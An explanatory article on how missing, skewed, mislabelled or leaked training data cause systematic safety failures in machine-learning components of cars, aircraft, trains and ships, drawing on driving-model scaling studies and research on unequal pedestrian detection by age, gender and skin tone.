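# Biased and faulty training data as a safety hazard in machine-learning components of transport systems

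## Learned components in transport and the ways their data can be wrong

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a program that recognises pedestrians, developers collect images of streets, mark the pedestrians in them, and run a training program that adjusts a mathematical model until its output matches the marks. A learned component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from such training. Cars, aircraft, trains and ships increasingly carry learned components, mostly to perceive their surroundings. If the training examples omit a condition of use or misrepresent it, the vehicle may act dangerously when it meets that condition.

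A typical learned component in a car is the pedestrian detector. It receives camera images and returns boxes around the people it finds, and an automatic emergency brake acts on those boxes. An aircraft may have a runway detector, which locates the runway in a camera's view during the approach. The *Concept Paper*, guidance on machine learning that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024, includes a visual landing guidance system among its worked cases. Some learned components use no images. One that recommends a cruising level to the pilots would work from figures such as wind and weight. A train can carry an obstacle detector that searches the track ahead for people, cars or fallen trees. A ship can carry a classifier that sorts nearby vessels by type, which matters because the rules of the sea give sailing boats and motor vessels different duties.

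### From examples to a score

Each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer the component should give. For a detector, the label is usually a box around an object and the object's class. The model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's answers on the training examples are from the labels, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss. The loss seldom reaches zero, according to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee correct answers on images encountered in service.

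Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to establish the model's behaviour, and the validation set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in the network. They keep the test set aside to assess the finished model, so it must be independent of the other two. EASA counts two datasets as independent when they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence.

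The usual measure for scoring a detector is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the labelled box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 10 pixels to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the score is 0.6. A common rule accepts a prediction at 0.5 or more. With a shift of 20 pixels, the score falls to 0.33, and the detector is marked as having both missed the pedestrian and raised a false alarm.

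Suppose a test set contains 200 labelled pedestrians, and the detector returns 190 boxes, of which 170 match a label. Its recall, the share of pedestrians it found, is 85%, so its miss rate is 15%. The other 20 boxes are false alarms, so its precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is about 89%. Detectors attach a confidence to each box, and lowering the confidence required to accept a box gives fewer misses and usually more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the required confidence falls.

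All of these scores compare the detector with the labels, which may differ from what was in the street. If an annotator overlooked a person and the detector finds them, the detection counts as a false alarm. The scores also give a person on the far pavement the same weight as a child in front of the bumper. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that training has the same flaw, because standard loss functions weight every example equally, while safety engineers consider both how often a situation occurs and how severe its outcome would be.

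### Hazards, requirements and conditions of use

The harm a wrong output can cause depends on the system around the component. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car not braking for a person in its path. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A safety requirement is a condition the system must meet to keep that risk acceptable, whereas a system requirement states what the system is for. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example of each from automated driving. The system requirement is that the car position itself in the correct lane for its next turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling at legal speed brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could reach the correct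 lane every time and still break the safety requirement by cutting in.

A component's error does not always produce a hazard. Abrecht and colleagues describe a detector faced with a road sign that orders drivers to stop but was not in its training data. If the detector fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for another that also orders a stop, the car still behaves correctly.

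Safety requirements apply within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. The car industry's definition, in the standard SAE J3016, covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. EASA's definition for aviation also includes the range and distribution of the operating parameters. An engineer can use a list of conditions to check whether a dataset includes fog at all, but needs a distribution to check whether fog occurs about as often in the dataset as in service.

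Developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) cites a published safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake with a learned component.

### Random and systematic failure

Safety engineers sort failures by cause, because the cause determines which remedy works. IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic control systems, distinguishes two kinds of failure, which Lundteigen and Rausand describe in *Failures and Failure Classification*. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and occurs at a random time. A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation removes it. The mistake may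 go unnoticed for years, but it produces a failure whenever a triggering condition occurs.

Vehicle sensors suffer both random and systematic failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classes a light detector's loss of sensitivity as a random hardware failure and a firmware crash as a systematic one. Engineers can estimate how often parts wear out, but they have no comparable figure for systematic failures. According to a note in IEC 61508, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, the events leading to such failures cannot easily be predicted. A second sensor protects against wear in the first, but if both share a design mistake, the same trigger will make them fail together.

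A data defect behaves like a design mistake. Suppose a training set contains no wheelchair users at dusk, the resulting detector fails to recognise them, and the manufacturer installs identical copies in every car of the model. Any of those cars can then fail when a wheelchair user crosses at dusk, until someone changes the data and retrains the detector or alters the system around it. Nothing has worn out, so a new camera of the same type will not help, and a second copy of the detector would have the same defect. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, treats the quality and completeness of datasets as a potentially significant source of systematic failures.

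Car engineers often use a different name for the same pattern. Their standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while its companion, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, in which every part works as built but the function still falls short. Abrecht and colleagues classify inadequate training as a functional insufficiency. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), which analyses an emergency braking system, likewise lists insufficient performance of the learned component and random hardware failure as separate events. Under either classification, the weakness is already in the component and an external condition triggers it.

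The phrase "whenever its conditions recur" needs some care when applied to a learned component. A frozen model normally gives the same answer to exactly the same image, but no two dusk crossings produce the same image, so the detector may miss some wheelchair users and find others. These misses look random from outside, but it is unsafe to treat them as random in calculations. Three images from the same second show nearly the same scene, so whatever hides a person in one is likely to hide them in the next. The chance of missing the person in all three is therefore likely to be higher than the one in a thousand that a 10% miss rate per image would give if misses were independent. A miss rate measured in one mixture of conditions also does not carry over to another.

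### Kinds of data defect

Some defects lie in a single example and others only in the dataset as a whole. *CaDO* (2026), a study of text datasets, makes this distinction and describes the second kind by comparing *p*, the share of one type of example in the dataset, with π, its share in the conditions of use. A coverage gap exists where *p* is far below π, even if every example present is correct, so checking each file for errors will not reveal it. For transport, it is practical to classify defects into five kinds.

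A dataset is complete to the degree that it contains all the conditions specified in its requirements, so missing conditions are failures of completeness. Gaps can also appear when the world changes after data collection ends. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets. A detector trained on such a dataset would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, even though the rider moves at a bicycle's speed. Even small changes can cause failures. The National Academies describe a drone that had learned to race and beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew such drones once the track had changed a little.

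Training data can include the relevant conditions but still be unrepresentative because their proportions are wrong. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners, reports datasets with too much daylight and clear weather. Such a skew is a defect when nobody chose or recorded it, but developers sometimes oversample rare events on purpose because their severe consequences may justify more examples than their frequency alone would.

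The four forms of label error are missing labels, spurious labels, misplaced labels and labels of the wrong class. Some errors come from careless work and others from unclear instructions, which can lead two careful annotators to label the same scene differently. One practitioner in the interviews recalled uncertainty over whether a pedestrian on a scooter should count as relevant.

Unsuitable data come from the wrong source. Images from a camera at roof height may be poor training data for a system that uses a low bumper camera, and simulated images may lack the glare and dirt of real ones. Simulation supplies rare cases and spares developers manual labelling, but the IET cautions that simulated data can represent the world only as well as the model that generated them. Faulty measurements are also unsuitable data. EASA uses "inlier" for an erroneous value that falls inside the permitted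 range, such as a Fahrenheit temperature in a column of Celsius readings. Inliers are hard to find because they look plausible.

Leakage means that the training and test sets share examples or contain closely related ones. The two sets may contain duplicate images, neighbouring frames of one video, or the same people, according to *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026). They can also share locations. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes work on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the performance of mapping methods dropped significantly when researchers separated the training and test locations geographically. Developers can also spoil a sound split by training until the test score satisfies them, a practice that *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020)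 warns against. Leakage inflates the test score and so hides any other defects in the component, though it need not make the component itself worse.

Other authors divide the categories differently. The interview study classes the surplus of daylight data as an annotation error, and *CaDO* omits overlap between training and test data.

### Four uses of the word "bias"

In this field, "bias" mostly means a systematic difference between a dataset and the conditions of use. Its simplest forms are missing conditions and skewed proportions. Data bias can also cause bias in the social sense, which is unequal treatment of groups of people. The IET gives the example of a model trained on data that included people of only one ethnicity, which may fail to identify people of other ethnicities. In a pedestrian detector, this unequal treatment is also a safety defect.

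Statisticians use "bias" for an error that comes from wrong assumptions in the learning process, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. More data of the same sort will not correct it. In a neural network, a unit multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w* and adds a constant parameter *b*, called the bias, giving *wx + b*. This kind of bias has nothing to do with fairness or faulty data.

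### Why tracing code to requirements misses data defects

Ordinary software also fails systematically, and engineers have an established defence. They write down what the system must do, break this into requirements on individual software units, trace the code to those requirements and test it against them. Tracing reveals any code that has no requirement and any requirement that has no code. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 requires evidence of this work for each software component, including a specification of its safety requirements and verification of its units, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

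Engineers cannot trace a requirement for a learned component's behaviour to specific lines of code. The code of a neural network describes general arithmetic, and engineers can check every line of it. The IET accepts that the learning algorithm itself can meet conventional standards. But the network's parameters determine how it distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "detect pedestrians at dusk". Measuring how many lines of code a test has run also helps little. In a typical network, an image of an empty road runs the same lines as an image of a crowded crossing, so a test can run the whole program without triggering the defect.

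The requirement is incomplete because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so developers use labelled examples instead. These examples serve as the specification, and an error in them acts like an error in a requirement. The model learns the error, then passes a test set that contains the same error. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, concludes that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

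More testing closes only part of the gap. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems can reach under IEC 61508. The comparison is loose because the first rate is per image and the second is per hour of operation, but the rates are too far apart for the units to matter much. The IET doubts that testing alone could demonstrate even the failure rates in current safety standards, and calls for other kinds of argument as well. In aviation, EASA now expects part of the evidence to come from controls on how developers collect, select and label their data.

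## How training data determine what a component does

Training sets a component's parameters by reducing the average loss over the training examples. The parameters therefore depend on how common each kind of example is in the dataset, as well as on what the examples contain.

### The average and its parts

Let *x* be an input, *y* its label, *f*(*x*; θ) the model's answer with parameters θ, and ℓ the loss. For *N* examples, training searches for the θ that makes this average small:

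*L*(θ) = (1/*N*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*; θ), *yᵢ*)

The training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss on those examples, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the dataset contains 10,000 pedestrians walking in daylight and 100 at dusk, the total loss includes a hundred times as many daylight terms as dusk terms, all weighted equally.

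Sorting the examples into conditions that do not overlap, such as daylight, dusk and fog, splits the average into parts:

*R* = Σ *p*(*g*) × *R*(*g*)

Here *R*(*g*) is the average error in condition *g*, and *p*(*g*) is that condition's share of the data. This breakdown by condition applies to both the training loss and the miss rate in a test. Replacing *p* with π, the condition's share in operation, gives the error in use.

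Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in every condition, and dusk accounts for 1% of the pedestrians in the dataset. If the miss rate at dusk rises to 50%, the overall miss rate on the dataset rises only from 5% to 5.45%. A developer who watches only the overall figure could mistake this increase for noise. But if dusk accounts for 10% of the pedestrians the car encounters in operation, the overall miss rate in operation rises from 5% to 9.5%.

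Training can favour a change that makes a component miss more people at dusk, if few of the training images show dusk. Using the miss rate as a stand-in for the loss, a change that adds 45 percentage points at dusk can still lower the average if it removes half a point everywhere else. A large network may avoid this trade-off because it has enough parameters to fit all its training examples, including the rare ones. But it must still recognise people in new dusk images, and a hundred examples give it little to generalise from.

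Many dangerous situations make up far less than 1% of driving data. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, for unusual and difficult scenes such as a cyclist losing control or a fire at the roadside. Software selected 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total. At that share, if a component's error rate in such scenes rose from 5% to 100%, its average error rate would rise by less than 0.03 percentage points.

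*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study at the chip maker NVIDIA, shows the same arithmetic in a real driving model. The researchers trained models to predict from camera images where a human driver's car would be three seconds later. The table gives the distance between the predicted and actual positions for a model trained on 8,192 hours of data.

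| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.88 m |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.73 m |
| Lane change | 3.0% | 1.54 m |
| All | 100% | 0.91 m |

The overall error is close to the lane-keeping error, although the error in turns is about twice as large. Using three cameras instead of one hardly changed a model's overall error, so a team that judged the extra cameras by that figure would have seen no reason to fit them. But with 512 hours of data, the extra cameras reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4 to 5%.

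Developers can train a component to minimize its loss in the worst condition instead of its average loss. This requires knowing which condition each example belongs to, as *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Few driving datasets record every condition that might matter.

### Shortcuts

A model can lower its training loss by using any cue that predicts the label in the training data, even one that has nothing to do with the object. If most pedestrians in a dataset are on zebra crossings, the stripes help to predict a pedestrian, and a detector may come to depend on them. Researchers call this a shortcut. Networks tend to use simple cues such as colour, texture and background over evidence that is more meaningful but harder to learn, according to *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026).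 The standard example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows from pictures taken in pastures and then fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

*CausalVAD* (2026) describes how the same thing could happen in driving. A model may use a pushchair as a cue for a pedestrian and neglect the person's appearance. If cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, the model may learn to slow down for intersections rather than for braking cars. Either shortcut works in most scenes, so the average score stays high, and errors occur mainly in the minority of scenes where the cue is absent or misleading. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes this pattern across many fields of machine learning.

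The car's own motion is a particularly strong shortcut for driving models, because a car that has gone straight for the past two seconds will probably go straight for the next two. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists results on the nuScenes dataset for a small network that used the car's own motion but no camera images, and for UniAD, a well-known model that plans from camera images. The small network predicted the recorded path with an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.66 metres for UniAD. It could not have reacted to a child stepping into the road, but nuScenes contains too few such moments to affect its score. Naumann's team left the car's past path out of their model's inputs for this reason.

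Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained driving policies, which are models that choose a car's actions, on traffic that Waymo had recorded. They then removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 validation scenes. With every other vehicle gone, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. Jeon and colleagues infer that the policies relied partly on the presence of other vehicles, probably because most of the recorded scenes contain several. The policies may have used lines of cars to tell where lanes run, but the experiment did not identify the cue.

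### Inputs unlike the training examples

The result of the removal experiment has another possible explanation. Scenes with no other vehicles were rare in the training data, so the policies may have driven badly because the input was unfamiliar. Removing vehicles both takes away a cue and creates an unusual scene, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The loss depends only on the model's outputs for the training examples. Many parameter settings can give almost the same loss but different outputs for other inputs, and nothing in the formula favors the safer settings. The model also has no built-in way to withhold an answer. A typical classifier converts its scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the classes it has learned. If it has learned only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, it must divide the 100% among those three even when the image shows a loose horse, and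 it may give one of them 95%. High confidence is therefore not evidence that the training data contained anything similar. A detector can also return no box, in which case the horse counts as background.

Models can cope with some situations missing from their training data. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted recorded driving into 23 types of scenario and withheld two from training: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. A model trained on 50,000 examples of the other types had a larger error in the withheld types than in similar ones it had seen. With 2 million examples, the difference nearly disappeared, and in the highway case the model did better than in types it had trained on. It had seen fast driving and cars steering around obstacles at low speed, and it could combine the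 two.

A new situation may thus be harmless if it recombines familiar elements. But the elements that are familiar to a network may differ from those that seem familiar to a person. The racing drones in the National Academies report, for example, failed when their track was slightly altered. Developers have to test which elements are familiar to the network, because they cannot tell by inspecting the dataset.

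### Recorded drivers as labels

Some learned components choose the car's path as well as perceiving its surroundings. In imitation learning, developers record human drivers and label each moment with what the driver did next, usually the path the car followed over the next few seconds. An end-to-end model learns to go directly from sensor data to a path in this way. The path labels don't have to be drawn by hand, but the model is trained to reproduce the drivers' habits along with the rest of their driving.

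InsideEVs reported in 2023, for example, that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the new version of the company's driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), had no line of code for stopping at stop signs and had learned from videos of human driving. Tesla's *Article 39* page, which lists how the system departs from United Nations rules on driver assistance, describes a neural network that imitates safe, high-quality human driving. Tesla includes this approach among the incompatibilities because the UN rules are written for systems that follow fixed rules.

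If the recorded drivers creep through stop signs at walking pace, a component trained to imitate them gets the lowest loss by creeping too, and a full stop counts as an error. Teslarati reported in 2023 that US officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy such habits. Companies can choose whose driving they use for training. For the Waymo study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used only manual driving by the company's safety drivers. That should remove many bad habits, but careful drivers seldom need to brake hard or swerve, so their recordings probably contain even fewer examples of escaping danger than other drivers' do.

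The loss is also a poor measure of good driving. It usually measures distance from the recorded path, so stopping a metre too far forward adds the same amount to the loss whether or not the car has crossed a stop line. Zheng and colleagues found that their models' scores for obeying traffic rules rose unsteadily as the training data grew, and they point out that the loss did not include the rules. A distance-based loss also penalises reasonable alternatives to the recorded path. If half the drivers pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass one metre to the right, a model that minimises squared distance and outputs a single path will output the midpoint, which leads into the obstacle. Many newer models avoid this by producing several candidate paths.

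Xu and colleagues asked expert raters to score possible paths in difficult scenes, then compared those scores with the usual distance measure across 19 submitted models. The two measures were only mildly related. One model whose distance error was among the smallest had a lower rater score than most of the others.

A planner's errors also affect its later inputs. In an open-loop test, researchers compare the planned path with the recorded one, and the car never follows the plan. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and the model plans again from the resulting position. If the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, the next image is taken from a position that competent drivers rarely occupy, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return. The model's mistakes have produced a distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the inputs it receives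 in use.

Look used closed-loop simulation to separate planning failures from perception failures. It kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced the learned planner with each of sixteen planners written by hand from textbook methods. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than the learned planner. In 80 cases with a stationary car, the learned planner hit the car in 31 and the best textbook planner in 13. Over the whole test, the learned planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those runs with the same perception. The learned planner therefore had enough information to avoid those 31 crashes. The experiment does not prove that the learned planner's training data caused them, since the planners also differed in design, and one fully learned model, WA-JEPA, scored higher than the best textbook planner on the same scenarios.

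To find out why their policies crashed, Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the predicted near-future positions of surrounding vehicles from a network's internal values. Before collisions, the signal for the relevant vehicle stayed weak and diffuse until about the last second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres. In the model that copied recorded drivers, overwriting the internal prediction for another vehicle changed the policy's own plan in 36 of 59 cases. The plan could therefore respond to a better prediction, but the prediction came too late. Jeon and colleagues describe the training data as heavily skewed towards uneventful driving, in which late predictions would rarely have raised the loss.

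Evidence from public roads is harder to interpret. In 2025 the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. Its evidence included 18 complaints alleging that cars entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. Several incidents of another type happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there. The repetition would fit a systematic failure, but complaints describe only what a car did, so they cannot show whether the cause was a demonstrator's habit, a missing training example or a fault elsewhere in the system.

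### What more data and larger models change

Developers often respond to such failures by collecting more data and training a larger network. Several teams have measured the effect of adding data by training the same network design on progressively larger datasets and fitting a curve to the error.

Zheng and colleagues, from the carmaker Li Auto, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions, increased the training data from 10,000 to 4 million recorded examples. The open-loop error fell in proportion to *N*<sup>−0.188</sup>, where *N* is the number of examples, so doubling the data cuts the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. Closed-loop results did not follow this curve. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, and the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

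Naumann's team at NVIDIA fitted a curve of error against training data in which some error remains however much data the model receives. Starting from 8,192 hours of data, they estimated that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000, and a 5% improvement 273,000. As data were added, errors in lane changes fell more slowly than errors in lane keeping.

These estimates apply to a small network with 18.4 million parameters, and enlarging it helped a good deal. A model with 31.5 million parameters matched the smaller one's accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data. For lane changes, the rarest manoeuvre, it needed only 1,815 hours, so size helped most where examples were fewest. The improvement did not carry over to closed-loop tests on two simulated highways. The distance the car covered before leaving the road levelled off at around one kilometre once training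 data reached 256 hours, and adding capacity to the planning part of the network did not increase it.

Waymo's study is the best evidence that scale improves driving itself. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving to train 84 models with up to 118 million parameters. In closed-loop simulation, the number of failed scenarios fell steadily as training compute increased. Different inputs may explain why NVIDIA's results plateaued and Waymo's didn't. Waymo's models received a map and the positions of road users, while NVIDIA's had to interpret simulated camera images. Waymo's dataset was also more than fifty times larger.

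The Waymo result does not show whether performance improved in rare conditions. A scenario counted as failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The researchers chose varied and interesting scenarios for the test, but they reported one total for all of them. They gave separate open-loop curves for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but not for pedestrians at night or vehicles stopped across a lane. The total could fall without any improvement in a condition that makes up 0.03% of the scenarios.

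Jeon and colleagues examined how particular weaknesses changed as the training data grew. The policies lost less performance on empty roads, so scale had weakened their dependence on the presence of other vehicles. With more data, the policies also learned to disregard distant vehicles, but they still did not single out the nearby vehicles that were approaching.

Some developers hope that models already trained on internet text and images will have knowledge that driving logs lack. Xu and colleagues found that planners built on such models improved clearly with additional driving datasets, while planners of another common type improved little. However, fluent explanations are weak evidence of understanding. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models' accuracy on questions about cause and effect did not correlate with the accuracy of their planned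 paths.

Collecting more data in the same way leaves the proportions unchanged. A condition that makes up 0.03% of the data accounts for 300 examples in a million and 3,000 in ten million, and a condition that the recording cars never meet is absent from both. Zheng and colleagues instead changed the proportions while keeping the total constant. They added examples of two types of scenario that their model handled badly, both involving merges or lane changes around side roads. Raising one type from 4,972 examples to 21,836 cut the model's open-loop error on it by a third. Raising the other from 643 to 2,569, still little more than 0.1% of a dataset of 2 million, cut the error on that type by about a quarter.

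If the first type had followed the general curve, the same improvement would have taken roughly eight times the whole dataset, or more than 14 million further examples instead of 17,000. This comparison is rough because a rare type need not follow the general curve. Nobody repeated the test in closed loop to see whether the smaller error meant fewer crashes. The improvement also depended on knowing which types of scenario were weak, which an overall average would not have shown.

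## Missing and unrepresentative data

Developers can add examples of conditions that a model handles poorly only after they notice the problem. Ordinary decisions about where to drive, which images to keep and what to label create most gaps in a dataset without anyone noticing.

### How gaps arise

A dataset can contain only what the recording vehicles passed. Companies that run self-driving cars expand city by city, and their cars still operate reliably on only a small fraction of the world's roads, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). Planners also have to limit costs. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes how they set targets for countries, weather and light, then look for the plan that meets them with the fewest kilometres of driving. Vehicles record conditions outside those targets only by chance.

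Bad weather is scarce even in well-known public datasets. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a study of pedestrian detectors, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted 277 rainy street images against 3,800 dry ones, and found too few with fog or snow to analyse. Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog scenes, has 101 images (*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Dangerous events are rarer still because people work hard to avoid them, and on railways almost nobody has recorded a real obstacle on the track. Such events need dedicated data collection.

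Data can also be lost after recording. *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* uses the term "exclusion bias" for the loss of important samples during preprocessing. For instance, a script that deletes overexposed frames as faulty removes many frames recorded while driving into a low sun, a condition the camera will still encounter in service. Test data can have similar gaps. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking them from view, because annotators could judge age and gender confidently only in such figures. This was sensible, but it means their miss rates leave out many distant and half-hidden people.

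"Measurement bias", as the same paper calls it, can arise when all the samples come from one source, such as a single model of camera. If the training and test images share that camera's quirks, a component that scores well on the test may still perform poorly with other cameras.

Some gaps exist because datasets have no class for certain groups of people. Driving datasets mostly label pedestrians, cars and cyclists without recording whether a pedestrian uses a wheelchair, walker or cane, according to *PMMA* (2026). Even if the label "pedestrian" is correct, developers cannot use it to calculate the miss rate for wheelchair users. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, found that existing specialised datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, and collected 467 images labelled to distinguish manual from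 powered chairs and several subtypes. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) notes that age labels are often missing too. Li's team had to add them by hand, and left out disability because annotators could not identify it consistently in images taken from a car.

### Unequal detection of people

Using those added labels, Li and colleagues tested eight published detectors on street images from Europe and the United States. They counted a pedestrian as found if a predicted box's intersection over union exceeded 0.5. The table gives miss rates averaged over the eight detectors. The skin-tone figures come from the American images alone, so they are comparable only with each other.

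| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The age gap is the robust result, statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. It was relatively larger in the better detectors. For example, Faster R-CNN, a widely used model, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. The sample contained only 591 children among 20,115 people, so Li's team repeated the comparison after discarding up to 80% of the adults, and the gap barely changed. This rules out the mix of adults and children in the test images as the cause, but the researchers did not retrain the detectors, so the check cannot show how the mix in the training images affected the gap.

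The gender gap appeared only at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men.

The evidence on skin tone is much less settled. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) sorted large, clearly visible pedestrians in BDD100K, a US driving dataset, into lighter and darker skin types, and tested eight models trained on MS COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. When a box needed an intersection over union of at least 0.75 to count as correct, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The models therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. A loose box could cause a car to misjudge distance if it estimates distance from the box's lower edge, though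 that is a less serious failure than missing the person.

Li's finding of almost no gap is consistent with this, since Li's team used the 0.5 threshold and the 3,513 skin-tone labels that Wilson's team had collected for its training images. An earlier version of Li's paper was titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. The current version reports no significant average difference, and three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. Both studies have too little data. Wilson's test images contained 100 darker-skinned people, and the researchers calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000, plus 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

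The choice of images can reverse a measured skin-tone gap. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) ran one detector, DETR, on 32,000 photographs with skin-tone labels. It did best on the lightest skin and worst on the darkest across the whole set. When they kept only images in which all the labelled people had the same skin tone, it did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. Reports of a skin-tone gap should specify the images and overlap threshold used to measure it.

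Even a system that detected all pedestrians equally well might still treat them unequally. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) is about general-purpose models that make the driving decisions, including whether to yield to a pedestrian already in view.

### Size, occlusion and pose

Detection rates can differ between groups of pedestrians for reasons other than defects in the training data. A child is smaller than an adult, so at the same distance the child covers fewer pixels. Dark clothes offer little contrast at night, and a parked car can hide a pedestrian's legs. A detector trained on a balanced dataset might still miss more children than adults. If the cause is too few pixels, a higher-resolution camera or a lower speed may help more than thousands of extra pictures of children.

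Li and colleagues accept that size may explain the age gap in detection. In their images, children's bounding boxes tend to be smaller than adults', and missed pedestrians' boxes tend to be smaller than those of detected pedestrians. They did not compare children and adults with boxes of equal height, which would have been the obvious control.

Pathiraja's team came closer by using Carla, a driving simulator, where they could repeat a drive with one type of pedestrian at a time. DETR was worse at detecting small bodies overall, but body size did not affect its confidence in correct detections of pedestrians close to the car, which favours the size explanation. Gender and skin tone had little effect in the simulator, although the team had only one simulated figure for each skin tone.

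After excluding small figures, Wilson's team tested other explanations for their skin-tone gap. When they also removed partly hidden people, the gap at the strict threshold grew slightly, to 74.6% against 62.1%. With a model trained on BDD100K, a gap also remained in daylight, so darkness could not be the whole cause. At night the model did better on darker-skinned people, but the night sample contained only 15 of them.

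They also gave the smaller group more weight in training by multiplying the loss on each darker-skinned person by three. The strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points. The low weight of darker-skinned people in the loss therefore explains little of the gap. But reweighting does not add new faces, clothes or backgrounds, so the experiment leaves open whether more varied pictures would have closed it.

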